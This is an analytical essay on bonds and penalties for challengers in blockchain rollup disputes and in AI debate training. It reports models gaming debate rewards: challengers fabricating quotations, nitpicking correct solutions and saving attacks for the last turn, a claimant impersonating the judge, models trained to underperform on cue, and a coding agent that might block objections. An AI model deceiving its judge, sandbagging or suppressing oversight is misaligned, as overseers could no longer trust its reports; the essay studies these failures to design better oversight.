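A challenger that checks every claim needs a larger reward. With a bond of 1,000, its expected gain per claim, 0.05 × (0.9R − 100), must exceed 200, so the reward R must exceed about 4,556. This assumes that it posts the bond only after finding an error. In Shi and Joo's formula, the challenger loses the bond on every claim that turns out to be correct, as if it had to post the bond before looking. Even with a perfect judge, the reward would then have to exceed (200 + 0.95 × 1,000)/0.05 = 23,000. Letting challengers see the evidence before they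 post a bond therefore greatly reduces the reward they need.

A dishonest challenger may want more than the reward. Let *V* be what a wrong verdict is worth to it beyond the reward, and *W* what the delay is worth whoever wins. If a spurious objection takes no work to write, the bond deters it only if

(1 − e)D > e(R + V) + W

With the same judge and reward, a bond of 56 is enough to deter a dishonest challenger who has no other motive. If delay is worth 2,000 to the dishonest challenger, the bond must exceed 2,278, which is still just low enough for an honest challenger to accept. Once the delay is worth more than 2,200, any bond that deters the dishonest challenger also deters the honest one. Doubling the reward to 1,000 would make honest challengers willing to post a bond of up to 7,000, but it would also double what an honest claimant loses when the judge is wrong.

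The designer often can't know what a delay is worth. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, imagine a computation that decides who receives 1,000 ETH (Ethereum's currency). The party about to lose the money could take on the job of computing the answer, post a 10 ETH deposit and submit a false answer to gain time. Teutsch and Reitwießner leave whoever orders the computation to set a suitable deposit.

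Even a challenger that is certain to win must have enough money to post the bond. Arbitrum's dispute system requires a stake of at least 3,600 ETH, according to *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026).

### When nobody expects an error

Bonds that stop people from making false claims create the verifier's dilemma. With no false claims to catch, challengers earn no rewards and stop checking, which makes false claims profitable again. The term comes from work on Ethereum in 2015, when the computers that added new transactions were also expected to check one another's for free. Time spent checking put them behind in the race to add the next batch.

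The dilemma undermines Shi and Joo's conclusion that truth is the only rational outcome once the bond is high enough. If everyone told the truth, the chance of an error would fall toward zero, and the bond needed to make checking worthwhile would grow without limit. Shi and Joo partly recognize this, and suggest paying some challengers to investigate even if they expect no profit.

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, work out where such a contest settles. A claimant gains *U* if a false claim passes and loses its bond *R* if somebody catches it. A checker pays *C* to look, receives *R* for catching a false claim, and loses *L* if it doesn't look and a false claim passes. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so both act at random. Each side's rate has to leave the other with nothing to gain from changing course:

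- The share of claims that are false is C/(R + L).
- The share of claims that the checker examines is U/(R + U).

The table applies these formulas with a checking cost of 200, a gain of 20,000 from a successful false claim, and no loss for an idle checker.

| Claimant's bond | Claims that are false | Claims checked | Claims that are false and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 5% | 83% | 0.83% |
| 8,000 | 2.5% | 71% | 0.71% |
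| 40,000 | 0.5% | 33% | 0.33% |

A bond ten times as large makes false claims a tenth as common, but it also reduces checking, so false claims pass only 60% less often.

In Mamageishvili and Felten's example, checking a claim costs $1, the bond is $1 million, the checker stakes $100,000, and $1 billion could be stolen through a false claim. About one claim in a billion is then false and goes unnoticed. With $1 billion at risk, the expected loss is about 91 cents per claim, nearly the cost of a check.

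Adding checkers makes false claims more common in this model, because the checkers share the reward. With 12 checkers instead of one, each examines 44% of claims instead of 99.9%. The chance that at least one checker examines a given claim stays the same, but false claims become almost six times as common. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore recommend as few checkers as possible, plus enough spares in case some go offline.

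*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) lets the checker challenge a claim without checking it. In the worked example, both sides stake the same amount *s*, checking costs *s*/24, a successful theft brings in 24*s*, and a winning challenger gets half the claimant's stake. In Landis's solution, the claimant is honest about 70% of the time and the checker skips one check in five.

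Those rates are not an equilibrium. If claimants were honest 70% of the time, checking would earn about 0.11s on average and a blind challenge would lose about 0.55s, so the checker would never skip a check. In equilibrium, with the same payoffs, one claim in 12 is false and the checker skips one check in 25. Nobody challenges blindly, because the bond makes the expected return negative. Landis's main conclusion still holds, since complete honesty isn't stable.

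Both models assume that false claims are deliberate. The coding agent's errors are more likely to be accidents, which don't become rarer because somebody is checking. If so, a reward above 4,000 would keep checkers at work for as long as 5% of claims are wrong. The dilemma would return as the agent improved, because an error rate of 1% would require a reward above 20,000.

These models leave out some of the reasons people check claims. Landis notes that frequent users of a rollup may run a checker to protect their own transactions.

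### Planting errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner's system, Truebit, lets people outsource computations from Ethereum. They reason that paying for checks doesn't ensure that anybody checks properly, and that paying for errors attracts nobody if there are no errors to find. Their answer is to plant some:

1. The claimant computes the answer and commits to cryptographic fingerprints of two solutions, one right and one wrong.
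2. A random draw then determines which one it must submit. The draw combines the claimant's secret number with data from the next Ethereum block, so the claimant can't predict the result and nobody else can see it.
3. Challengers decide whether to object without knowing whether an error was planted.
4. If it was, the claimant proves this by revealing the secret number and the right solution, and the challenger wins a jackpot.

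Truebit plants an error in one task in 1,000 on average, so if a check costs 200 units, the jackpot must be worth at least 200,000. Planting errors more often would allow smaller jackpots, but the average payment would still have to be at least 200 units per task. Whoever orders the computation pays for this through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner put at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task.

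Large jackpots also encourage cheating. If a claimant could win 1,000 ETH by challenging its own deliberate error and lose only a 10 ETH deposit, it would make 990 ETH without doing anything useful. The deposit therefore has to exceed the expected jackpot.

Truebit halves each challenger's prize with every additional challenge, to stop one person from collecting a jackpot under many names. But an attacker can exploit this by checking honestly until they find a planted error, then challenging it a hundred times, which leaves almost nothing for anyone else. If honest checkers give up as a result, the attacker can safely submit a false claim.

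Teutsch and Reitwießner respond that checkers should choose tasks at random. With an average of five honest checkers per task, the chance that at least one checks the false claim is above 99%. This works only if the checkers stay after losing their jackpots, and the attack is meant to make them leave.

Planted errors may work less well for programs and arguments than for computations. In Truebit, a challenger sees only a fingerprint of the submitted answer, so it can't tell a planted error from a real one. A planted bug in a program is visible, so a challenger could learn what planted bugs have in common and look only for those.

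Landis warns that if only the organization behind a rollup made deliberate mistakes, challengers might check only that organization's claims. Landis instead suggests hiding small rewards that checkers can find only by doing the work, so that they get paid even when every claim is correct.

Mamageishvili and Felten describe a similar scheme. Each checker must occasionally post a short message, and only someone who has computed the result can tell when a message is due. Checkers earn a payment for posting at the right time and lose their stake if they fail to post. In the cheapest version, the system pays on average only slightly more than the cost of checking.

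However, one operator can register many names and run the computation once for all of them. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that, with the default settings of one such scheme, payments on Arbitrum One could support at most two independent operators. This assumes the total reward doesn't shrink when more names join. Requiring proofs about a record 16 times as long would raise the limit to 29. A developer that paid ten copies of one model to check a claim might have the same problem, since the copies would probably miss the same errors.

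### Winning a challenge and earning nothing

A reward encourages checking only if the honest challenger actually receives it. Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, shows how a dishonest claimant can take it back. The claimant controls a second account that is registered as a challenger. When an honest challenger objects, the claimant challenges itself from the second account and makes sure that this dispute finishes first. If the winner receives a share *α* of the claimant's bond *B*, the claimant loses only

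(1 − α)B

If the winner receives the whole bond of 4,000, the dishonest claimant gets all of it back, and the honest challenger has spent 200 units for nothing. If the bond is 8,000 and the system destroys half, the winner still receives 4,000, but the claimant loses at least 4,000 whoever wins. The designer therefore has to choose two amounts, one to attract challengers and one that nobody can recover. According to Lee, most rollups give the winner nearly all of the bond, although Arbitrum guarantees only 1% and may decide to pay more.

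Lee also considers a claimant that has no second account but could auction the right to finish first. Every challenger wants the same prize, so they would bid almost its full value, and the claimant would collect the winner's payment. This version is less convincing because losing bidders also pay the fixed cost of taking part, while Lee's condition for joining requires only that the winner's gain exceed that cost. With two bidders, their valuations of the prize would have to differ by about twice as much as Lee's condition requires before either had reason to join.

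As one remedy, Lee proposes holding the reward until all disputes about a claim have ended, then allocating it by a rule fixed in advance. A claimant's second account would then gain nothing by finishing first. But somebody could still copy honest challenges, so Lee also suggests that challengers submit sealed decisions and reveal them later, which adds transactions and fees.

Sharing the reward among challengers may also help. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) examines whether a design can guarantee that honest challengers don't lose money while still deterring false claims. If only one challenger can win, this is either impossible or possible only under tight constraints. It is generally easier with several winners, although each challenger then has less reason to check.

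### Computations that never match exactly

A rollup's judge can rerun one step and compare the results exactly, but this doesn't work for most AI models. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order, so two honest runs can give slightly different results. A dishonest provider could run a cheaper model than the customer paid for and blame rounding for the differences. *EigenAI* (2026) makes the computation fully repeatable, so that a committee can compare outputs byte by byte.

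Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, allow for the differences instead. They ran several models on four types of chip, measured how much each operation's results varied, and set the tolerance at three times the largest variation. If a challenger's result differs by more than that, the two sides narrow the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. If the difference is larger than rounding could ever explain, a calculation settles the dispute. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the result is within the measured tolerance.

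The researchers then tried to change a model's output through many small alterations that stayed within the limits. Under the measured tolerances, none of their attacks on three models succeeded, and honest runs triggered no disputes. Under the looser theoretical limits alone, up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded. The system therefore needs the committee, and it depends on most of the committee's members being honest.

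TAO also has to allow for wrongful convictions. To deter a provider from running a cheaper model, the amount it forfeits must exceed

saving from cheating/(d − f)

where *d* is the chance of catching a cheat and *f* the chance of convicting an honest provider. Suppose cheating saves 800 units and the system catches 5% of cheats. With no wrongful convictions, the penalty must exceed 16,000. If 1% of honest providers are convicted, it must exceed 20,000, and at 4% it must exceed 80,000. At 5%, no penalty works, because honest providers lose as often as dishonest ones.

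This formula includes only the money a provider saves on computing by cheating. Yao and colleagues also consider a provider that wants to change a particular output, but they assume that doing so costs far more than the job pays. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar system to AI training, where a provider might want to insert a hidden backdoor, and also counts what the deviation is worth to the provider. With a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of wrongful rejection, a provider that could save 800 units by cheating needs to have about 17,800 units at stake, counting both the deposit and the payment for the job. If the backdoor is also worth 20,000 units to the provider, the amount rises to 440,000.

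The committee also needs the right incentives. In TAO's random audits, its members share part of the forfeited deposit if they find the provider guilty and receive a fee if they don't. Yao and colleagues require each payment to cover the members' costs but don't require the two to be equal. A larger payment for a guilty verdict would give members a reason to convict, which equal payments would remove.

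### Tasks without an exact answer

Shi and Joo want to use bonds for tasks such as reviewing code or choosing software tools for another AI agent. A challenger might object that the list of tools leaves out a good option or doesn't fit the stated purpose. No program can check such an objection by rerunning a step.

In their system, the judge is one or more agents that have posted bonds of their own. Anybody can challenge a ruling, and new judges then review it. Judges whose rulings are overturned lose their bonds. The process ends when a ruling goes unchallenged. Each deployment also publishes standards for interpreting tasks, including whether the spirit of an instruction outweighs its wording.

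Written standards and the prospect of an appeal thus replace the objective referee. But a ruling can only be checked against another ruling, so a judge earns its reward by predicting what later judges will decide. That works if later judges usually recognize the truth, but if they share a mistaken belief, the system punishes whoever is right. Shi and Joo warn that judges need to be independent for this reason. Three judges who each err 30% of the time would reach a wrong majority verdict about 22% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and 30% if they always made the same ones.

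Shi and Joo also assume that somebody can find and demonstrate any error at a finite cost, and they restrict the system to tasks where this is practical. An obfuscated argument may meet the assumption in principle, but the claimant's bond would have to cover the 400,000 units that a challenger needs to make the search worthwhile, and few honest claimants could post that much.

The prediction market Polymarket already settles bets with a system of this kind, a blockchain service called UMA. UMA accepts a bonded claim about a real-world event unless somebody disputes it within a set period, which lasts from two hours to two days. Holders of UMA's tokens vote on disputed claims, and the system penalizes those who vote incorrectly, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Since the vote determines the official answer, voting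 "incorrectly" can only mean voting against the result of the vote.

About 1.5% of claims lead to a dispute, which could mean that nearly all claims are right or that few people check them. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that large token holders can influence the results and that rulings can differ from what happened. In one chess championship, two players were declared winners, but the market could recognize only one.

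Language models could take over some of the judging. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) finds that advanced models with access to public information closely match UMA's final rulings. Using them would make judging cheaper, but a model that matches UMA voters' decisions would also repeat their mistakes.

The range of workable bonds narrows as the judge becomes less reliable. The table still uses a reward of 500 and a cost of 200, and assumes that a dishonest challenger can gain only the reward.

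| Chance that the judge errs | Lowest bond that deters spurious objections | Highest bond an honest challenger can bear |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 2,500 |
| 20% | 125 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 214 | 500 |
| 40% | 333 | 250 |

When the judge errs 40% of the time, no bond works at the current reward. Raising the reward to 5,000 would allow any bond between 3,333 and 7,000 to work, but honest claimants would forfeit 5,000 in 40% of disputes over correct claims. For tasks that depend on opinion, improving the judge is likely to help more than raising the reward and bond.

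## Charging an AI critic for objections that fail

For a model in training, the closest equivalent to a bond is a penalty that reduces the challenger's reward when its objection fails. Most debate training so far has had no such penalty, so its results show what a challenger learns without one.

### What challengers learn when objecting is free

In July 2026, a group of researchers reported training a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to debate itself about problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard test set of competition math. In the two-turn version, the claimant proposed a solution and the challenger criticized it. The four-turn version added a reply from the claimant and a second turn for the challenger. A judge then decided whether the solution was right. One judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was much weaker than the debaters, and the other was the same Qwen model.

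The researchers also trained claimants without a challenger. They let the judge set the reward for some, which they expected to work worst, and scored others against the known answers, which they expected to work best. With the weak judge, both versions of debate performed between these two methods. With the stronger judge, which could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, all four methods did about equally well.

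However, the challenger learned to condemn every solution harshly, whether or not it had found an error. In the four-turn version, it often called a solution correct at first, then called it incorrect in the last turn, when the claimant could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps in that version, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The stronger judge's accuracy also fell, but more slowly and by less.

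The claimant's solutions still kept improving. The training method ran eight debates on each problem and compared each solution's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose the judge has come to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. A correct solution then receives an average reward of 0.20 and a wrong one 0.05, so training still favors correct solutions. That would stop only if the judge rejected both equally often. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, also notes that the claimant can improve as long as the judge is informative on average.

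These results come from one training run per method. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and they think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

### Telling the challenger to be honest

An obvious way to prevent baseless objections is to ask the challenger not to make them. Kenton and colleagues tried this on harder problems in their DeepMind experiments. One prompt told the challenger to be an "Honest Broker" that confirms correct solutions and raises only errors that change the answer. Another asked for the strongest case against the solution. The challenger often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when both prompts led to the same nitpicking.

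The challenger did this because it earned reward only from votes against the claimant, so conceding a correct solution earned it almost nothing. A quibble about whether the numbers in a problem had to be real or complex rarely won a majority, but it sometimes won a vote or two. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words, the challenger made up quotations and falsely said that the claimant had misread the problem.

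In a plain-language account of their work, Kenton and colleagues say they don't mind if the challenger lies. They compare it to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. Only the claimant's first answer matters after training, and they want that answer to have survived the strongest attack available. They were less happy with the attacks, which relied on bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" error. The challenger's word limit is a penalty that works, since the claimant's accuracy collapsed without it, but it penalizes the challenger for length rather than for being wrong.

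Accepting a lying challenger is riskier when one model plays both roles, as it did here. David Africa, commenting on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, worries that training a model to be an aggressive debater could spread bad tendencies to its other behavior. In the DeepMind experiments, the claimant impersonated the judge or the challenger in nearly all its solutions when trained alone, but not when trained against a challenger. This is reassuring about the math solutions, but Kenton and colleagues did not test whether the model became less honest elsewhere.

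### The last word

The July researchers blamed the baseless objections on the design of their game, which didn't reward the challenger for honesty and always let it speak last. They suggested penalizing the challenger heavily whenever the claimant can show that an objection is spurious, and having both sides give their closing statements at the same time.

Competitive debaters have dealt with the last-word problem for decades. In American policy debate, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, neither team may introduce new arguments in its final speeches, and the team with the burden of proof speaks first and last. Under these rules, a challenger couldn't save its main objection for the end, as long as the judge ignored new arguments made then.

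Ethan Elasky points out in the comments that simultaneous speeches stop either side from adapting to the other's closing statement, but both can still save their best argument for last. Elasky would therefore combine them with the ban on new arguments. Another option, from Barnes and Christiano, is to let a debater give up some reward in exchange for another round. A claimant could use that round to answer a false last-minute attack.

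Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the claimant speak last. With the weakened judge, adding a rebuttal kept the verdicts more accurate, and the claimant's solutions became nearly as accurate as under the normal judge with a single critique. With the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference. It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from speaking last and how much from the extra speech. The claimant also used its rebuttals partly to shout back in capital letters.

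### How large a penalty should be

A change in speaking order still leaves the challenger with no reason to stay silent about a correct claim. A penalty would give it one. Suppose a successful objection earns 1, a failed one costs *L*, and silence earns 0. A challenger whose objection has a chance *q* of succeeding gains by objecting if

q − (1 − q)L > 0, or q > L/(1 + L)

| Penalty for a failed objection | The challenger objects if its chance of success is above |
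|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |

A failed objection has to score lower than staying silent. If the loser of a debate gets −1 and a challenger that concedes also counts as the loser, the challenger gets −1 whether it concedes or its objection fails. Changing the −1 to −10 wouldn't help, because both scores would fall equally. Conceding therefore needs its own score, as Elasky also notes.

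*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a rule in which the winner of an exchange gets 1 and the loser gets −2. If conceding scores 0, a debater should argue only when its chance of winning is above 67%. Honesty is a stable strategy under this rule as long as debates are likely enough to continue that someone can expose a false argument. But dishonest strategies may also be stable.

A penalty also suppresses good objections. Suppose a challenger quickly reviews each claim from the coding agent, whose claims are false 5% of the time, and suspects 80% of the false claims and 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it will suspect 40 false ones and 95 correct ones, so its suspicions are right about 30% of the time. Even with a perfect judge, a penalty of 1 would keep this challenger from objecting to any of them, and all 50 false claims would stand. With a penalty of 0.4, it would object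 to every claim it suspected, exposing 40 errors but also making 95 failed objections.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much a failed objection wastes. If it wastes 1,000 units of the claimant's and judge's time, and a successful one prevents 10,000 units of damage, then the critic should object whenever the chance of an error is above 1,000/11,000, or about 9%. A penalty of 0.1 gives the critic a reason to object in exactly those cases. With a perfect judge, the right penalty is the harm from a failed objection divided by the benefit of a successful one. A penalty of 1 is therefore correct only if a failed objection is as bad as a missed error, which seems unlikely for most software.

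An AI code reviewer that reports everything it suspects will find more real bugs, but it will also report more that don't exist. Developers had faced this trade-off by 2024, when OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code written by other models. CriticGPT helped people find bugs, but such critics can also report problems that don't exist, as Elasky and colleagues note.

### Persuading the judge and being right

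The threshold L/(1 + L) applies to the challenger's chance of persuading the judge, which can differ greatly from its chance of being right because real judges make mistakes. Arcadia Alignment gives the example of a programming problem about a token that starts at the center of a star-shaped network and moves at random. The program must calculate the average number of moves the token needs to visit every point. The claimant had guessed a formula from a single case, and it was wrong.

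Two critiques tested the formula on a network with one point on each side of the center, for which it gives 6. One critique also calculated 6 and said the formula happened to work there. The judge then gave the claimant a 59% chance of being right. The other critique calculated 4 and declared the formula broken, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as having found a counterexample.

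The correct answer is 5, because the token reaches one end in a single move and then needs four more, on average, to reach the other. Both critiques got the arithmetic wrong, and one of the errors made the claimant look bad. The judge reached the right verdict, but the same kind of mistake could just as easily lead a judge to reject a correct formula. A reward based on the verdict would be the same in both cases.

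Suppose the judge upholds valid objections with probability *v* and spurious ones with probability *s*. A penalty deters the spurious ones and spares the valid ones only if

s/(1 − s) < L < v/(1 − v)

As with bonds, no charge works unless the judge upholds valid objections more often than spurious ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured three judges' accuracy when the challenger was right and when it was wrong. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to these figures, using each judge's error rate when the challenger was wrong as *s*.

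| Debater and judge | Judge right when challenger is right | Judge right when challenger is wrong | Penalty must be above | Penalty must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 90.3% | 56.4% | 0.77 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 87.5% | 46.6% | 1.15 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 77.5% | 52.2% | 0.92 | 3.4 |

A penalty of 2 would work for all three pairs. This is only a rough guide, since the challengers in these tests were free to agree with the claimant, and they mostly erred by approving wrong answers rather than by raising false objections. They may also have been wrong mainly on harder questions, where the judge would have struggled anyway.

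A bigger problem is that nobody had trained these challengers to win. The July experiments showed that training raises *s*. If a challenger could persuade the judge to uphold 90% of its objections, valid or not, the penalty would have to exceed 9 to deter the spurious ones, and it would then deter the valid ones too. It is probably better to penalize failed objections from the start of training, while the judge can still tell valid objections from spurious ones, than to wait until the challenger has learned to mislead it.

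Human judges can be swayed as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a misleading early framing. The rewriting shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it accused the real culprit or an innocent suspect. The study was too small to establish the effect of any one technique.

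Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so their result may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. But training similarly selects for whatever sways the judge. A penalty of 1 would deter a spurious objection with a 45% chance of success. If that chance rose by 8.6 points to 53.6%, the challenger would object despite the penalty.

### How able the judge has to be

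In the two code pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate, the challenger was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also did less checking of its own once a challenger joined, because it could summarize the objection instead. The smaller gpt-oss model, acting as judge, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only from the claimant, but in only 16% to 31% when it also heard from a challenger.

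The June 2026 version of their study added math problems and found that debate helped in five of eight pairings, compared with letting the claimant argue for its answer unopposed. I count only four. For gpt-oss on math, the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with the unopposed claimant, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. But it scored 0.750 when it saw only the claimant's solution, so in that pairing the challenger only offset the harm done by the claimant's further arguments.

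Even a challenger that is right may have trouble convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a challenger on known answers to say whether a solution was correct, and it learned reasonably well. But it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge seldom changed its verdict. With such a judge, a penalty for failed objections would often punish a challenger that had correctly identified an error.

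Before training starts, a developer can test the judge on claims with known answers, giving it both valid and invented objections, and measure how often it upholds each kind. If the rates are similar, improving the judge will do more good than any penalty for failed objections.

### Whether to train the challenger at all

If training teaches the challenger to bluff, a developer could leave it untrained and train only the claimant. Arcadia Alignment studied this without training any models, using a method called best-of-N. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. A weaker model judged the results. Picking the solution the judge liked best out of ten or twenty imitates the effect of training the claimant, and picking the most damaging critique imitates the effect of training the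 challenger.

The experiment used 28 questions covering programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Without a challenger, picking the judge's top-ranked solution made the programming answers less accurate, because the judge ranked some wrong solutions above right ones. Adding a critique corrected this. Adding a reply raised accuracy further on programming and the puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs.

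Picking the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one added almost nothing. Arcadia Alignment calls this result inconclusive because the method is too noisy to detect small gains. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a good deal, while searching for the most damaging one mostly didn't. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to avoid training a challenger, because several honest attempts to find a flaw may be more useful than one very persuasive attack.

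Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion and consider it essential to train both the claimant and the challenger. In their preliminary runs, training a claimant against a fixed challenger worked no better than having no challenger. Wu and colleagues (2026) also found in *RLAC* that trained challengers did better than fixed ones when models wrote free-form text and code.

These results may not conflict. Choosing the best of ten solutions puts little pressure on a challenger, whereas a claimant in a long training run has many chances to discover what a fixed challenger overlooks. I therefore give more weight to the training results, although Kenton and colleagues provide few details of theirs. The best-of-N experiments also can't show how a challenger would respond to a penalty, because the challenger was prompted not to concede.

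### Penalties that researchers have tried

No published experiment seems to have tested the July 2026 remedy, in which a debate challenger loses reward when its objection turns out to be spurious. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some early runs, which might have given the challenger a reason not to attack, but those runs did no better than training without a challenger.

Elasky and colleagues plan to train with a similar rule. When claimant and challenger disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if the answer is wrong, and neither gains or loses if it is right. If all these gains and losses are the same size, a challenger that expects the judge to rule correctly should object when it thinks an error is more than 33% likely. The threshold would be 50% if there were no penalty for missing an error. Penalizing missed errors as well as failed objections thus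 lets a developer set a substantial penalty for failed objections without making the challenger too reluctant to object.

Other researchers have penalized false objections by comparing them with known answers, so a critic can't escape the penalty by being persuasive. In *ReCrit* (2026), a model reviews a solution to a scientific question and may change the answer. It scores 1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for spoiling a right one, 0.6 for leaving a right one alone, and −0.1 for leaving a wrong one alone. If changing a wrong answer always corrects it, the model should make a change only when it thinks the original is more than 59% likely to be wrong.

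Brown, Kirch and colleagues rewarded a challenger with 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so when it objected to a true answer it missed the point it would have earned by agreeing. They first trained it to accept false answers about health, after which it caught 8% of them. They then tried to undo this. When it lost the point for every false answer it accepted, it was catching 74% by the end of training and was still improving. The less reliably it lost the point for these mistakes, the more slowly it recovered. A developer who penalizes failed objections but seldom notices missed errors could likewise end up with a challenger that learns to agree and is slow to unlearn it.

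The claims that most need a challenger don't have known answers. A developer could still apply the penalty on questions with known answers and hope that the challenger behaves the same way on the rest. Brown and colleagues have some evidence on this from a separate experiment with debaters that had learned to answer everything incorrectly. Training them on other subjects almost completely restored their accuracy on health questions, but it barely helped when a prompt told them to underperform on health. The behavior a challenger learns from the penalty on checkable questions may carry over in the same way, as long as it has no reason to treat uncheckable ones differently.

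## Stopping a party from winning by delay

Penalties and bond forfeitures take effect only after the judge decides. Even without a good argument, a party that expects to lose can try to delay the decision or make the dispute so expensive that its opponent drops out first.

### Paying to continue a debate

In one of Barnes and colleagues' physics debates, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the iceberg's density varied. To stall, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a question.

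Splitting debates into rounds made this harder but created another way to stall. If a random draw decided which debater chose the next point to examine, a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever it won the draw. Barnes and Christiano noticed that the debate might then never reach anything the judge could understand. For example, suppose the honest debater must win ten draws in a row to reach a single checkable step, and each win by its opponent sends the debate back to the start. With even odds on each draw, reaching that step would take 2,046 rounds on average.

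Barnes and Christiano therefore made continuing cost a small part of the score:

1. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to pay to continue.
2. If neither is, the debate ends.
3. If only one is, it pays and chooses the next point.
4. If both are, a random draw picks one of them.

A debater now loses points each time it argues in circles. Its opponent can wait until it stops before spending points on its own line of argument. This works as long as the judge gives no credit to an argument that never reaches a checkable step.

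A penalty for each round can also silence an honest debater. Suppose a win is worth 100 points, each further round loses the debater 4, and the honest debater needs ten more rounds to reach a step the judge can check. If the debate stopped now, the judge would have to guess and would have a 50% chance of ruling correctly. After those ten rounds, the chance would be 90%. The extra rounds would raise the honest debater's expected score by 40 points, but the penalties would cancel that gain, so it has no reason to continue. If the penalty were 1 point, the honest debater could continue for 40 rounds before losing that gain, but a dishonest debater could repeat itself for 100 rounds before losing as many points as a win is worth.

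Obfuscated arguments are the worst case. A challenger that has to guess where the error is has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it in ten rounds. That chance is worth less than a tenth of a point, so almost any deduction for continuing would make the challenger stop. The judge might then misread its silence. In their earlier rules, Barnes and colleagues told judges that if a debater had let an objection stand, the judges would probably have found it valid. That inference is fair only if contesting an objection loses the debater no points, because otherwise the debater may have stopped to avoid the deduction.

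Refunding the winner's charges would help. The honest debater in the example would then lose the charge only in the 10% of cases where the judge is wrong, so it could bear a charge of up to 40 points per round instead of 4. Rollups give such refunds.

No penalty is large enough to prevent delay if the dishonest side always has another convincing reply. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* acknowledges that in that case a human judge could not tell an honest outcome from a dishonest one, and it assumes that such replies are at least hard to find during training.

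### Why a challenge window lasts a week

The parties to a rollup dispute make their moves by sending transactions to Ethereum. Whoever assembles the next block can leave a transaction out. An attacker who controlled more than half of the money staked on Ethereum could keep an honest party's moves out of every block until the party ran out of time, and a false claim would become final.

Rollups allow about a week for challenges so that people can stop a censorship attack, not because disputes take that long to play. L2BEAT, a group that monitors rollups, outlines the timeline in *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*. Ethereum's users would take up to a day to notice the censorship and five more to agree on and install new software that punishes the attackers. The honest party would then have the last day to make its moves.

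That schedule may be too optimistic. One commenter points out that Ethereum's emergency change after the DAO theft took nearly a month. An attacker could also spread the censorship over many moves. In a dispute with about 70 moves, the honest side makes 35, so delaying each by five hours would use up just over a week. L2BEAT notes that people would have to detect this pattern within a day as well.

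L2BEAT estimates that about four and a half days would be enough if rollups no longer had to survive a majority attack. This allows three hours for each of the 35 moves to get past block builders who are trying to exclude them.

An AI developer that runs the judge and carries the messages itself doesn't need a week-long challenge window to guard against blocked objections. The window only has to be long enough for the challenger to check the claim. But a coding agent with access to the system that delivers objections might be able to block them, and the window would then also have to give people time to notice.

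### Many false claims under different names

Most rollups use chess clocks to stop a party from stalling within a dispute. Each side's clock runs only when that side has to move, so a party that stalls uses up its own time. However, an attacker can start many disputes by posting several false claims under different names (a Sybil attack).

*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) compares ways of handling such an attack. Rollups can take the disputes one at a time, eliminating one false claim in each. They can pair off the claims in a knockout tournament, which eliminates about half of them per round. Or the honest side can dispute every false claim at once. The table assumes one true claim and seven days per round.

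| False claims | One at a time | Knockout | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 days | 28 days | 7 days |
| 1,000 | 19 years | 70 days | 7 days |
| 1,000,000 | 19,000 years | 140 days | 7 days |

Fighting all the claims at once is quickest, but against a million false claims the honest side needs enough money and computers to fight a million disputes at the same time. In a knockout tournament it fights one dispute per round, because most false claims are matched against each other.

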